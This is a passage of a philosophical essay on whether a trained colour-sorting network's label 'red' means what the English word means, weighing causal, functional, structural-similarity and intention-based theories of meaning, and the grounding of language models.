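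Shea's account of representation combines an internal state's causes with its uses. A task function, in his terms, is roughly an outcome that a system achieves across a range of inputs and circumstances as a result of selection, learning or design. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. For the sorter, the outcome could be getting red chips into the red bin. The label then refers to red if its correlation with red helps the sorter do this, and printing "red" for chip O is an error because it sends an orange chip to the red bin. Shea sets aside beliefs and conscious states, so his account is easier to apply to a sorter than a theory of human belief would be.

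Fodor raised a difficulty for functional theories too. Where frogs evolved, almost every small dark moving thing was food, so we can say either that evolution favoured snapping at food or that it favoured snapping at small dark moving things. A functional theorist can reply that frogs survived because they ate food, and that catching small dark things helped only because those things were food. A similar reply works for the sorter only if success at its task depends on the chip being red, not just on the camera's readings.

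### Interpretation from outside

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson studied meaning by asking how an interpreter could work out an unknown language from what its speakers say and when they say it. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker, as the stimulations that would prompt her to assent to it and those that would prompt her to dissent. For the one-word sentence "Red", these are patterns of light at the eye. For the sorter, they would be the patterns of light at the lens that make it print "red" and those that make it print something else. The label would have the same stimulus meaning as the word if the same patterns prompted both.

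By this measure the printout for chip O isn't an error, because the light from O under the lamp is one of the patterns that prompt the label. Quine accepted the same consequence for people. A good imitation of a rabbit can produce the same stimulations as a rabbit, so he insisted that stimulations, not rabbits, prompt the speaker's assent. He also didn't think that stimulus meaning fixes reference. A foreign word that speakers use whenever a rabbit appears might refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, and we couldn't tell which by observing what prompts it. We can therefore use Quine's test to compare when people and the sorter use "red", but not to determine what either of them refers to.

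Davidson wanted interpreters to look past the senses to the objects that speakers talk about. Under his principle of charity, an interpreter assigns meanings that make speakers mostly right by her own standards, since she can recognise a mistake only against a background of agreement. On this approach, the sorter's "red" refers to red if that interpretation makes the best overall sense of its printouts. The disjunction makes all 220 printouts correct and red makes only 200 correct, so the disjunction would be the better interpretation if only the number of correct printouts mattered. But Davidson also expected interpreters to attribute errors that they can explain, and a strange lamp explains the other 20 printouts well. If the warehouse always used the lamp, treating those printouts as errors would be less convincing.

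Davidson later added triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. On this account, they are thinking about the common cause of their responses. Training partly fits this structure. A chip causes both a person's name for it and the network's output, and the engineers adjust the network until the output fits the name. But the people don't change their naming in response to the sorter. Davidson also thought that only creatures with beliefs can mean anything. An interpreter could use his method to read the printouts, but Davidson would probably have denied that the sorter meant anything by them.

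### Reflectance, light or pixel values

We can't decide whether the label refers to the chip's reflectance, the light coming off it or the camera's pixel values by asking which best predicts the label. In the invented week, exactly 220 chips gave a red reading more than twice the green one, and those were the 220 chips that got the label "red". So the readings predict the label perfectly, and we can tell from the label whether the ratio of red to green was above 2. Once we know the readings, knowing the reflectance doesn't improve the prediction.

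Roche and Sober show how general this difficulty is by examining eight theories that determine content only from causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can solve the problem of error and some can solve the problem of distance, but none can solve both. Roche and Sober point out that this failure is a reason to consider theories that use something besides probabilities.

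Fodor's theory also has trouble explaining how the label could refer to red chips rather than to the readings they produce. Red chips cause the label only by way of the readings, so if engineers disconnect the readings from the label, red chips no longer cause it either. But a blue filter over the lens could stop red chips from producing high red-to-green ratios without breaking the connection between those ratios and the label. By Fodor's test, then, the label refers to the readings. When the same problem was raised about human thought, he replied that indefinitely many patterns of stimulation can make someone think of a horse, and that no closed list of them could be what the thought is about. This reply doesn't help with the sorter, because the rule "red more than twice green" covers every reading that prompts the label.

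Dretske relied on perceptual constancy. A surface looks much the same colour in different lighting, so the experience carries information about the surface and not about the particular light reaching the eye. The sorter lacks this constancy, so its label "red" carries information about the ratio in any light, but about the chip only in daylight. If we apply Dretske's reasoning across both lights, the word "red" may refer to a property of surfaces while the label refers to a property of the light or the readings, even if the word and the label agree on every chip in daylight.

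Engineers could give the sorter some constancy by keeping a white tray in view and dividing each chip's ratio by the tray's. With the same invented numbers, a perfectly white tray has a ratio of 1.25 in daylight and 1.625 under the lamp. The division gives 1.44 in daylight and 1.42 under the lamp for chip O, and 1.77 and 1.82 for chip P. With a boundary at 1.6, the sorter would print "orange" for O and "red" for P in both lights. Its labels would then correspond more closely to the chips' surfaces than to the light coming off them, although the camera would still give identical readings for P and T in daylight.

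A functional theory offers another way to conclude that colour vision represents properties of surfaces. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), the philosopher Karen Neander proposes that when a perceptual system has the function of responding to several links in a causal chain, its states represent the most distant of those links. For colour vision, that link is the surface's reflectance properties, which Neander calls "kolors". The pigment and the paint factory are further back in the chain, but the rule excludes them as long as the system has no function of responding to them.

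Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, think this view is wrong for people. A shade of red and a shade of violet look more alike than either looks like yellow, but their reflectances are less like each other than either is like the one for yellow. If colour experiences represented reflectances, they argue, similarities in how colours look should match similarities in reflectance. They also argue from introspection that experience represents simple qualities, such as bluishness, which physical objects arguably never have. Colour vision would then always misrepresent surfaces, but consistently enough to be useful. Neander allows that colour words might not refer to kolors, but she maintains that perceptual states represent them.

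Neither argument applies directly to the sorter. Its printed words don't resemble one another as red resembles violet, and it presumably has no experience to introspect. So its label might refer to a reflectance property even if Mendelovici and Bourget are right about human colour vision. In that case, if the English word gets its reference from what people's experiences represent, the label and the word would refer to different properties, however well the sorter worked.

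### What training on human names adds

Functional theories need a history of success and failure, and training provides one. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives a lower probability to a chip's recorded name. This resembles natural selection, because the success of earlier adjustments explains the network's final weights. Training also provides a standard independent of the network's output, so the network is wrong if it gives "red" the highest probability when the recorded name is "orange".

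But this standard is agreement with the record, which can contain mistakes like Pat's in Cappelen and Dever's mortgage example. When it does, a network that reproduces the mistakes has a lower loss than one that names the chips correctly, so strictly speaking, training selects for predicting the record.

On Millikan's theory, what the label represents depends on what uses it. During training, only the loss calculation uses the label, which requires it to match the recorded name. Once the sorter is in use, staff and customers use the label, and they need red paint. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, but the feedback here also consists of recorded names. He counts deliberate design as a source too, and the engineers wanted red chips in the red bin. Both theories can therefore give the label the function of marking red chips, but only by relying on people's purposes.

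Training in daylight also can't separate being red from having a ratio above 2, since both fit the training chips equally well. Suppose the engineers had added photographs taken under the failing lamp and kept the names people gave the chips in daylight. No boundary on the ratio alone would then have worked, because O has a higher ratio under the lamp than P has in daylight. If the tray was in view, training would have favoured weights that made the label depend on the tray as well. There would then be much better reason to think that the label has the function of tracking surfaces.

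In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask a similar question about language models. Their title adapts the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could look up any string of characters, but would find only more characters. A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position, although it works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. The published version (2026) argues that a model's internal states can still be about the world, whatever people take them to mean, if they have suitable causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

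Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people wrote the training text in response to the world. To argue that models can meet the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that follows text prediction. If human judges prefer the more accurate of two answers and training makes such answers more probable, the model's success depends on facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can meet the second condition in limited domains. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that tracked which player held each square. When researchers altered those states so that a piece changed sides, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position.

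The sorter meets the first condition more directly, since light from the chip reaches its camera. But in a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model that takes pixels as input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. The paper's example is CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They doubt that its states refer to things in the world, because its training has no clear standard of success beyond matching them.

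The sorter resembles CLIP in this respect, because it learns to match chips with names. But both differ less from language models than they seem to, because the judges' preferences are also a record, and training on them rewards a language model for repeating the judges' mistakes. The judges' standard concerns the world because they were trying to assess accuracy. Similarly, the people who named the paint chips looked at each one and tried to name its colour correctly. If the judges' preferences can give a language model's states a function that concerns the world, the names should be able to do this for the sorter's states.

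In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) doubts that such preferences are enough. He argues that functional theories gained their credibility from animals, whose states evolved through activities such as feeding and fleeing, whereas language models get their connection to the world from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people rely on others too. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it. This example answers the objection that an indirect connection can't support reference, though a difference from animals remains. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry, but a sorter that keeps misnaming chips isn't harmed, and only its owners have a reason to correct it.

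Another objection comes from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of fine-tuning could decide whether a model's states are about anything, since earlier training produces most of its abilities. The objection could also apply to the sorter if its engineers took a network that already processed images well and trained it only briefly on colour names. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a system can do is separate from what its states are about, so a short stage of training can introduce a new standard of correctness without adding much ability. They also imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained one. In their view, its states would refer to nothing at first, but even brief further training could begin to change that.

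Even if training gives the label a function, that function might not be to track what English speakers call red. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or fully "alien", because the model can track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing the world as people do. For a sorter trained only in daylight, one such feature is a red reading more than twice the green reading. If the label refers to that feature, which coincides with red on the training chips but not under the lamp, the printout for chip O is correct.

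## The view that shared meaning is shared internal structure

On the two views so far, something outside the sorter settles what its label refers to, either the speakers who named the training chips or the property that makes the machine print the label. On a third view, the label's meaning depends on how the machine's internal states are arranged. English speakers judge red to be more like orange than like green. Suppose the sorter's states for red chips are also closer to its states for orange chips than to its states for green ones, and the other colours match in the same way. Its "red" then has much the same place among its labels as the word "red" has among English colour words. Supporters of this view think the label and the word mean the same because they have the same place.

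### Meaning as a position

Suppose the sorter's network has three hidden units between the camera readings and the output. Each chip gives every hidden unit a value, called its activation, and the three values can be treated as the coordinates of a point. After training, red chips tend to produce points in one region of this activation space and green chips in another. The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of meaning, state-space semantics, on such spaces. Churchland (2007) explains in *Neurosemantics* that the theory's supporters take a concept to be a point, region or trajectory that plays a significant role in such a space. Their main opponents think of concepts as word-like elements in an inner language.

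The theory has some support from psychology. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) say that it explains why different people make similar judgements about how alike things are, and why people identify a word faster when it follows a related word than when it follows an unrelated one.

According to Townsend's *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), each axis of the space in Churchland's early examples stood for a property. A state's position along the axis showed how much of that property the input had, so two states had the same content if they had the same coordinates. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that we can compare positions in two people's spaces only if the spaces have the same axes. But saying that axes in two spaces stand for the same property is already saying that they have the same meaning, and the theory was supposed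 to explain sameness of meaning.

Internal structure can be hard to compare across networks. If one sorter has three hidden units and another has four, there is no obvious way to match their axes. Even two sorters with three units each can end up with very different weights, because training usually starts from random weights.

Fodor and Lepore also objected that the theory makes the meaning of each of a person's thoughts depend on the meanings of all the others. They argued that if it does, and if nobody can tell whether two people's thoughts are related in even similar ways, communication and language learning would be impossible.

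Churchland later stopped relying on the axes. In his revised account from 1998, which Shea quotes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. This account requires a way to compare relative positions across spaces, which Churchland took from Laakso and Cottrell.

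### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a state's meaning depends on its relations to other states, but deny that we can't compare those relations between systems. They show the same *m* stimuli to two networks and record the hidden activations. In each network they calculate the distance between every pair of points, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. They then correlate the two lists:

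r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the distances between the same two stimuli in the two networks, and x̄ and ȳ are the average distances. The result is 1 if the distances in one list are all the same multiple of those in the other, around 0 if the lists have no linear relation, and negative if pairs that are close in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

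With three chips there are three distances. The activations in this example are invented:

| | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chip | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.20, 0.20, 0.50) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| Orange chip | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.35, 0.50, 0.80) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| Blue chip | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.60, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Distance from red to orange | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Distance from red to blue | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
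| Distance from orange to blue | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

The distances in X differ from their average by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and those in Y by −0.15, 0 and 0.15. The products of these differences add up to 0.03. The correlation is this sum divided by the square root of 0.02 × 0.045, which is also 0.03, so the correlation is 1. Y has an extra hidden unit and its distances are 1.5 times as large, but neither difference affects the correlation. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points wouldn't affect it either, because the distances would stay the same.

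In Z, the red chip is closer to the blue chip than to the orange one. The differences from the average are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the correlation with X is −0.01/0.02, or −0.5.

Churchland also proposed a formula, which Townsend reports. For each pair of points, it divides the difference between the two networks' distances by their sum, then averages the results and subtracts that average from 1. This gives 0.80 for X and Y but 0.83 for X and Z, so by this measure X is more like Z than like Y. Townsend compared the two measures on other examples, found that they can give conflicting results, and preferred the correlation because it is more sensitive to the relevant aspects of structure. Someone who thinks meaning depends on shared structure needs to say which measure is right and why.

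### Four "species" of colour network

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on networks that named colours. They used spectrophotometer readings, which record how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, from 627 colour samples. Each sample was red, yellow, green, blue or purple. For their first experiment they kept twelve readings per sample and prepared four kinds of input, which they compared to the senses of different species:

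- The real encoding used the twelve readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding turned each reading into an eight-digit binary number, for a total of 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian encoding used five inputs per reading. Each input had its own preferred value and was more active the closer the reading was to that value.
- The sequential encoding ignored the readings. It numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and used the three digits as inputs.

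The sequential encoding could work because the samples were ordered by colour. The first 115 were red and the next 120 yellow, so a sample's number carried some information about its category. But the encoding preserved this order only partly, since sample 345 was as close to sample 245 as sample 244 was.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights. Each network had three hidden units and one output unit per colour. They trained on 523 samples and used the other 104 to decide when to stop. They then presented all 627 samples to each trained network and recorded the hidden activations, which gave 196,251 pairwise distances per network.

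Networks with the same encoding had very similar structures, with all correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and their correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals who categorise things in the same way can represent them similarly even if their senses differ.

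Some of these input encodings were very similar, however. When Laakso and Cottrell applied their measure to the inputs, the correlation between the real and Gaussian encodings was nearly 1, so the agreement between networks with those two encodings is unsurprising. The binary encoding is a better test, since its correlation with each of those two was only about 0.6. The sequential encoding was almost uncorrelated with the rest.

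In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a version of the sequential encoding and a real encoding with all 61 original readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the mean correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. The networks hadn't simply copied their inputs, since the mean correlation between hidden activations and inputs was only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

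But the correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time. That is plausible, since the gap between the encodings was smaller in the first experiment. Still, the result shows that networks can learn the same colour names yet have quite different internal structures. On the usage view, their "red" labels could still refer to the same property, because they come from the same human word. Someone who thinks meaning is internal structure would have to say the labels differ considerably in meaning.

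### How much the shared labels explain

All the networks in each experiment learned the same five colour labels for the same samples. Training rewards a network for giving all red samples one output and all green samples another, which encourages it to put samples of the same colour close together. Some of the similarity in structure must come from this shared training.

In principle, labels could produce a perfect score on their own. Two networks with at least four hidden units could each put all samples of a colour at a single point, with the five points equally far apart. Every distance in each network would then be either zero or one fixed amount, so the correlation would be 1. But red would be no closer to purple than to green in either network, so neither would have the structure that is supposed to give "red" its place among the colours.

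Townsend tested the influence of labels more directly. He trained 120 networks to sort the same 627 samples into the five hues, and their structures had an average correlation of 0.90. He also trained networks to sort the samples by lightness or by chroma, the strength of the colour. The average correlation was 0.96 among the lightness networks and 0.81 among the chroma networks. Between tasks, the averages were lower: 0.17 for hue and lightness, 0.33 for lightness and chroma, and 0.57 for hue and chroma. The samples and readings were the same throughout, so the large differences must come from what the networks learned to sort by.

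He then averaged the points for each hue to find a typical red, a typical yellow and so on, and compared only the distances between these averages. The correlation was 0.92. The labels can't easily explain this result, since each hue had its own output unit, which made every pair of labels equally different. The networks probably arranged the hues in similar ways because they all received the same spectra. Within a single hue, the average correlation was 0.66, so the networks were less similar in how they arranged samples with the same label.

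A high overall score doesn't guarantee agreement of this kind. Townsend also trained networks with 5 to 25 hidden units to recognise people in two sets of photographs. Comparing all the photographs gave average correlations of 0.83 and 0.74, but comparing only the average points for each person gave 0.07 for both sets. The networks all grouped photographs of the same person together, but the distances between people in one network were almost unrelated to those in another. Colour networks could likewise have a high overall score even if red was next to purple in one and next to green in another.

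### Comparing machines with people

Neuroscientists use the same basic method to compare networks with brains. They call it representational similarity analysis, after *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008), whose aim was to test computer models against recordings of brain activity. It is hard to say which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron or recorded patch of brain, so researchers compare the distances between each system's responses instead, as in Laakso and Cottrell's method. According to *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024), a table of these distances describes how well the system can tell the stimuli apart. Two systems' tables can therefore match even when their labels for the stimuli differ.

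For the paint sorter, we can treat each chip's three human cone responses from the earlier calculation as a point in one space, and its three camera readings as a point in another. Chips P and Q are then 0 apart for people but 28.5 apart for the camera, while P and T are 23.4 apart for people and 0 apart for the camera. Across the three pairs of chips P, Q and T, the correlation between the human distances and the camera distances is −0.5, even though people and the sorter call all three chips red.

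We can add two more chips, a green one that reflects 10, 60, 20 and 10 per cent of the light in the four bands and a blue one that reflects 70, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. The correlation then rises to about 0.77, although neither the camera nor human vision has changed. With thousands of ordinary chips, a few mismatched pairs like P and Q would barely change the correlation. So we can't say how similar the two structures are without choosing a set of chips, and if meaning depends on structure, something has to make one set the right choice.

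Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that the method has led to contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision, possibly because researchers draw mistaken conclusions about mechanism from its scores. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing distances pair by pair can't capture the overall shape of a space.

### Similar meanings need not be true of the same things

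Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore replied that a measure of similarity in meaning would be of little use even if Churchland had one. They argued that a theory of meaning should specify the conditions under which a sentence is true. Expressions with the same meaning apply to the same things, but expressions with only similar meanings usually don't. For example, being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if Nixon is in a coma, it is false that he is dead.

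This objection applies to the sorter. Chip O is orange, which is similar to red, but if the label "red" refers to red, the sorter makes a mistake when it prints that label for O. Even if the sorter's structure had a correlation of 0.9 with that of English speakers, we still wouldn't know whether the label's extension includes chip O.

Fodor and Lepore consider whether a theory based on similarity could use approximate truth, so that a statement is roughly true if its subject is similar to the things its predicate applies to. They answer that things are always similar in some particular respect. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. The respect in which things are similar also matters when we explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in a stone that only resembles one, and a warehouse customer who wants red paint may well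 refuse orange.

They also argue that similarity can't explain how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of sentences. Cats and leopards are both felines, so "cat" is similar in meaning to part of the sentence "The leopard is on the mat". Leopards and explosions are both dangerous, so that sentence is partly similar to "The explosion caused a lot of damage". But nothing in the explosion sentence is similar to "cat". The example mainly shows that similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, and it matters little for a machine that prints single words.

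Shea accepts that it would make no sense to speak of similar contents if contents could never be identical, but he replies that Laakso and Cottrell's measure allows for identity when the correlation is 1. Two networks would reach that correlation if they had the same design and starting weights and learned from the same samples in the same order. This rarely happens in practice, so similarity is usually the more useful notion.

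But a correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee that two labels apply to the same things. Suppose two sorters differ only in where "red" begins, at a red-to-green ratio of 2 in one and 2.25 in the other. All their distances before the last step are the same, so the correlation is 1, yet one prints "red" for chip P and the other prints "orange". Churchland could answer that a concept is a region and that the two regions have different boundaries, but he would then need to compare boundaries as well as distances.

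### Neurons and what they stand for

Fodor and Lepore also think that Churchland confused two kinds of space. The axes of a semantic space stand for properties, such as the width of the nose in a space for faces. Each axis of a neural space is the activation of one neuron or hidden unit. Fodor and Lepore think that Laakso and Cottrell, who compared neural spaces, showed at most that systems with different numbers of neurons can be in similar neural states. Showing that these states have similar contents would take a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore say Churchland never gave.

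Churchland suggested that when one system has fewer dimensions than another, we can look for the smaller space inside the larger one. Fodor and Lepore give an example in which this wouldn't preserve content. Suppose my concept of a rock is a position on three scales, from hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. You put rocks at the same position on these scales, but you also have a scale for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. My space fits inside yours, but our concepts of a rock don't seem very similar.

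They make a parallel point about brains. In a small brain, a pattern of activity might have the function of making an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and kept the connections between them, the pattern might no longer have that function, since its effects would also depend on the other neurons.

The rock example is less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's measure than for Churchland's suggestion, because the measure compares whole sets of distances, not whether one space can be found inside another. If you think rocks are highly animate, they will be further from bricks and closer to animals in your space than in mine, which would normally lower the correlation. We would miss the difference only if we tested too few things, such as rocks alone.

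Shea thinks Fodor and Lepore are wrong to keep treating each hidden unit as a semantic dimension. He proposes that clusters of points are what have content, such as the cluster that red samples produce. Networks with different numbers of hidden units can sort samples into the same clusters, so their states can have the same contents. On his account, a cluster represents a property that its samples share and that helps the network do its task. When people train a network on labelled examples, the meaning of its outputs depends on the trainers' intentions.

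This answers Fodor and Lepore, but it gives up much of the view that shared meaning is shared structure. For Shea, the distances between points only help to determine which points belong to the same cluster, and a cluster's position relative to other clusters isn't part of its content. Two networks could therefore represent the same colours even if they arranged them differently. In his view, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure is good evidence that networks trained on the same samples and outputs have the same contents, but a low score doesn't show that their contents differ. What a cluster refers to depends on the samples and the purpose of the training, much as in the functional theories of the previous section.

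Churchland's own account has a similar problem, because it includes causal relations as well as relative position. If causal relations to red things can make an axis stand for redness, Fodor and Lepore ask, why can't causal relations to dogs make a thought be about dogs, whatever its position? Yet Churchland could hardly leave causal relations out, because in Putnam's example, speakers on Earth and Twin Earth could have identical internal structures but refer to different liquids by "water".

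A defender could say that relative position determines some part of meaning other than reference, such as how a person thinks of a colour. That position might explain why a designer who wants something close to red would consider orange before green. On this view, the sorter's label and the English word could refer to the same property but differ in meaning. Structure would no longer determine whether they refer to the same thing.

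### Different histories

People learn different things about the things their words refer to. Philosophers call this collateral information, and it is a problem for a theory on which a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a scale that my conceptual space lacks. They ask how many such differences our concepts can have before they stop being similar, and say that Churchland's theory provides no answer.

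Calvo Garzón (2003) argues in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* that Churchland can't use Laakso and Cottrell's networks to meet this challenge. According to Shea, part of Calvo Garzón's argument is that networks would almost certainly arrange their points differently if they had learned from different samples or from the same samples in a different order.

In their second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell did shuffle the order of the samples in every round of training, and networks with the same encoding still had average correlations of about 0.93. But all their networks learned from the same 627 samples, so the more important part of the objection stands. A person learns "red" from blood, berries, brick walls and traffic lights, whereas the sorter learns it only from paint chips. Their experiments therefore can't show how much the structures of a person and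 a sorter would have in common.

Shea answers that different histories make identical structures unlikely but not impossible, and that similarity may be enough for most explanations. He also answers more directly that the arrangement of points isn't part of their content. A supporter of the structural view can use only the first answer. She could add that ordinary speakers sometimes seem to mean slightly different things by a word when their experience differs greatly. But if a person and a sorter disagree about a chip near the boundary of red, this answer makes it hard to tell whether one of them is mistaken or they mean different things by "red".

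### How the points are paired

To compare two networks, Laakso and Cottrell need to know which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. They assume that we can label each point with the stimulus that produced it. They can then compare, for example, the distance between the points for samples 12 and 40 in one network with the distance between the points for those samples in the other.

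The correlation between networks X and Z depends on how we pair their points. Both networks have points at (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1), so the points form the same triangle in each, but the networks differ in which chip produces which point. The correlation is −0.5 if we pair the points by chip, but it would be 1 if we paired them by coordinates. Pairing by coordinates would match red in X with blue in Z. We reject that pairing because we know which chip each network was responding to, and this is a fact about the network's surroundings, not about its internal structure.

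For most purposes this is harmless. An engineer who wants to know whether two sorters treat the same chips as similar has to show both the same chips anyway. But it is a problem for the view that a label and a word refer to the same thing because they have the same place in two similar structures. The comparison pairs the sorter's state with a person's state because the same chip caused both, so it already relies on a causal connection to the chip.

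Townsend reports that Churchland thought we could usually find the pairing without any common reference point, because two complicated shapes generally fit together in only one way. Researchers have since tried to pair machine representations of colours with human ones using only the distances between colours. Whether this can work depends on how irregular the arrangement of colours is. If every other colour were as far from orange as from purple, we could swap orange and purple without changing any distance, and we could not tell which was which from structure alone.

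## The view that labels refer only through the people who use them

A thermometer reading of "20" is about the temperature of the room. Warm air makes the mercury rise, but the mark "20" stands for twenty degrees Celsius only because the maker chose that scale and readers know it. The paint sorter's "red" may be like that mark. On this view, the label refers to red because its designers and readers use it to talk about red, and it would refer to nothing without them.

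The usage view also relies on people, but it allows the sorter's label to refer in its own right, as a customer's word "vermilion" does even though she borrowed it from others. On the present view, the label refers only through the people who use it.

### Why meaning might require intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

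1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita said something false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal, even though her listeners would naturally have chosen the other meaning, which would have made her sentence true. They conclude that her intention helped determine what she said.

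This shows at most that intentions choose between meanings a word already has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. A word in itself is only a shape or a sound that could mean anything in some possible language. Conventions narrow down the meaning, but the speaker has to be following one set rather than another. For example, the letters r-e-d also spell the Spanish word for "net". Nothing about the ink on a printout makes the word English, so on this argument someone's intention has to determine the language.

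Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which affect what people do even if people can't put them into words, so speakers needn't think about any of this. Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and she implicitly intends to speak of the animal because her concept of it leads her to say "bat". Conventions also limit what she can intend. In Toronto, she can't use "boot" for part of a car because she has no reason to expect listeners to understand her.

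Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how a model processes text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and gives each a number. Engineers use the same kind of network for images and proteins, so they doubt that a model has any way to represent that its numbers stand for language. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, so they think that if it has any implicit intention, that intention is to predict tokens.

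Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever thing it means. This is true of the first step at most. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that later steps adjust a word's vector to fit the words around it, so "racket" near "tennis" ends up with a different vector from "racket" near "din". They cite evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a model can separate two uses of "bat" without intending to refer to an animal.

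The second premise is much easier to accept for the sorter, which compares two camera readings and prints a name. If the first premise is also true, and the intentions must be the machine's own, then the name it prints has no literal meaning.

### Borrowing a word without intending to

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalists' point that speakers can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but they deny that this makes intentions unnecessary. They reject a principle they call Weak Deference, on which a word has its usual meaning if its user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. They think the user must also intend to defer, as Kripke required.

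In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of the Peano example, Lucy reads the name on a web page and repeats it to her teacher. Reading the page gave her a concept of Peano, and that concept leads her to use the name, which is enough for her to defer implicitly to the page's author. If she later gives the name to a pet aardvark, a different concept will explain her use of it. They think nothing in a model could make this difference. Mandelkern and Linzen object that many people refer successfully without ever thinking about reference or speech communities, but implicit deference doesn't require such thoughts. So the two sides disagree mainly about how little an intention requires.

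Koch thinks a model's design can take the place of the intention, because engineers built it to apply words as the writers of its training text did. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training uses the text only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. Koch's suggestion works better for the sorter, whose engineers trained it to name chips as people had named them. But if the engineers' purpose secures the reference, the label still refers through people.

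Cappelen and Dever propose an account that doesn't rely on intentions, in which a system can denote whatever was the dominant source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if most training text containing "Muhammad" concerned a famous boxer, a model that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. They also point out that effects don't generally represent their causes. For example, scratches left by paint chips on a sorter's tray don't refer to the chips.

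### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore a milder position they call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions but can still produce meaningful text. The view builds on a comparison by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues, who likened the models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written.

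They distinguish basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet in the basic way, because an agent produced it. The name in a printed copy of the book refers to him derivatively, through its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier, the name on the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare.

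Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald compare these models with a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each copied word has a meaning, but they think that if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like a pattern the wind made in sand. A modern model differs because its output depends on whether its training text was intelligible. If engineers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that its sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of their words and what joins those words into a meaningful sentence, even when the sentences are false.

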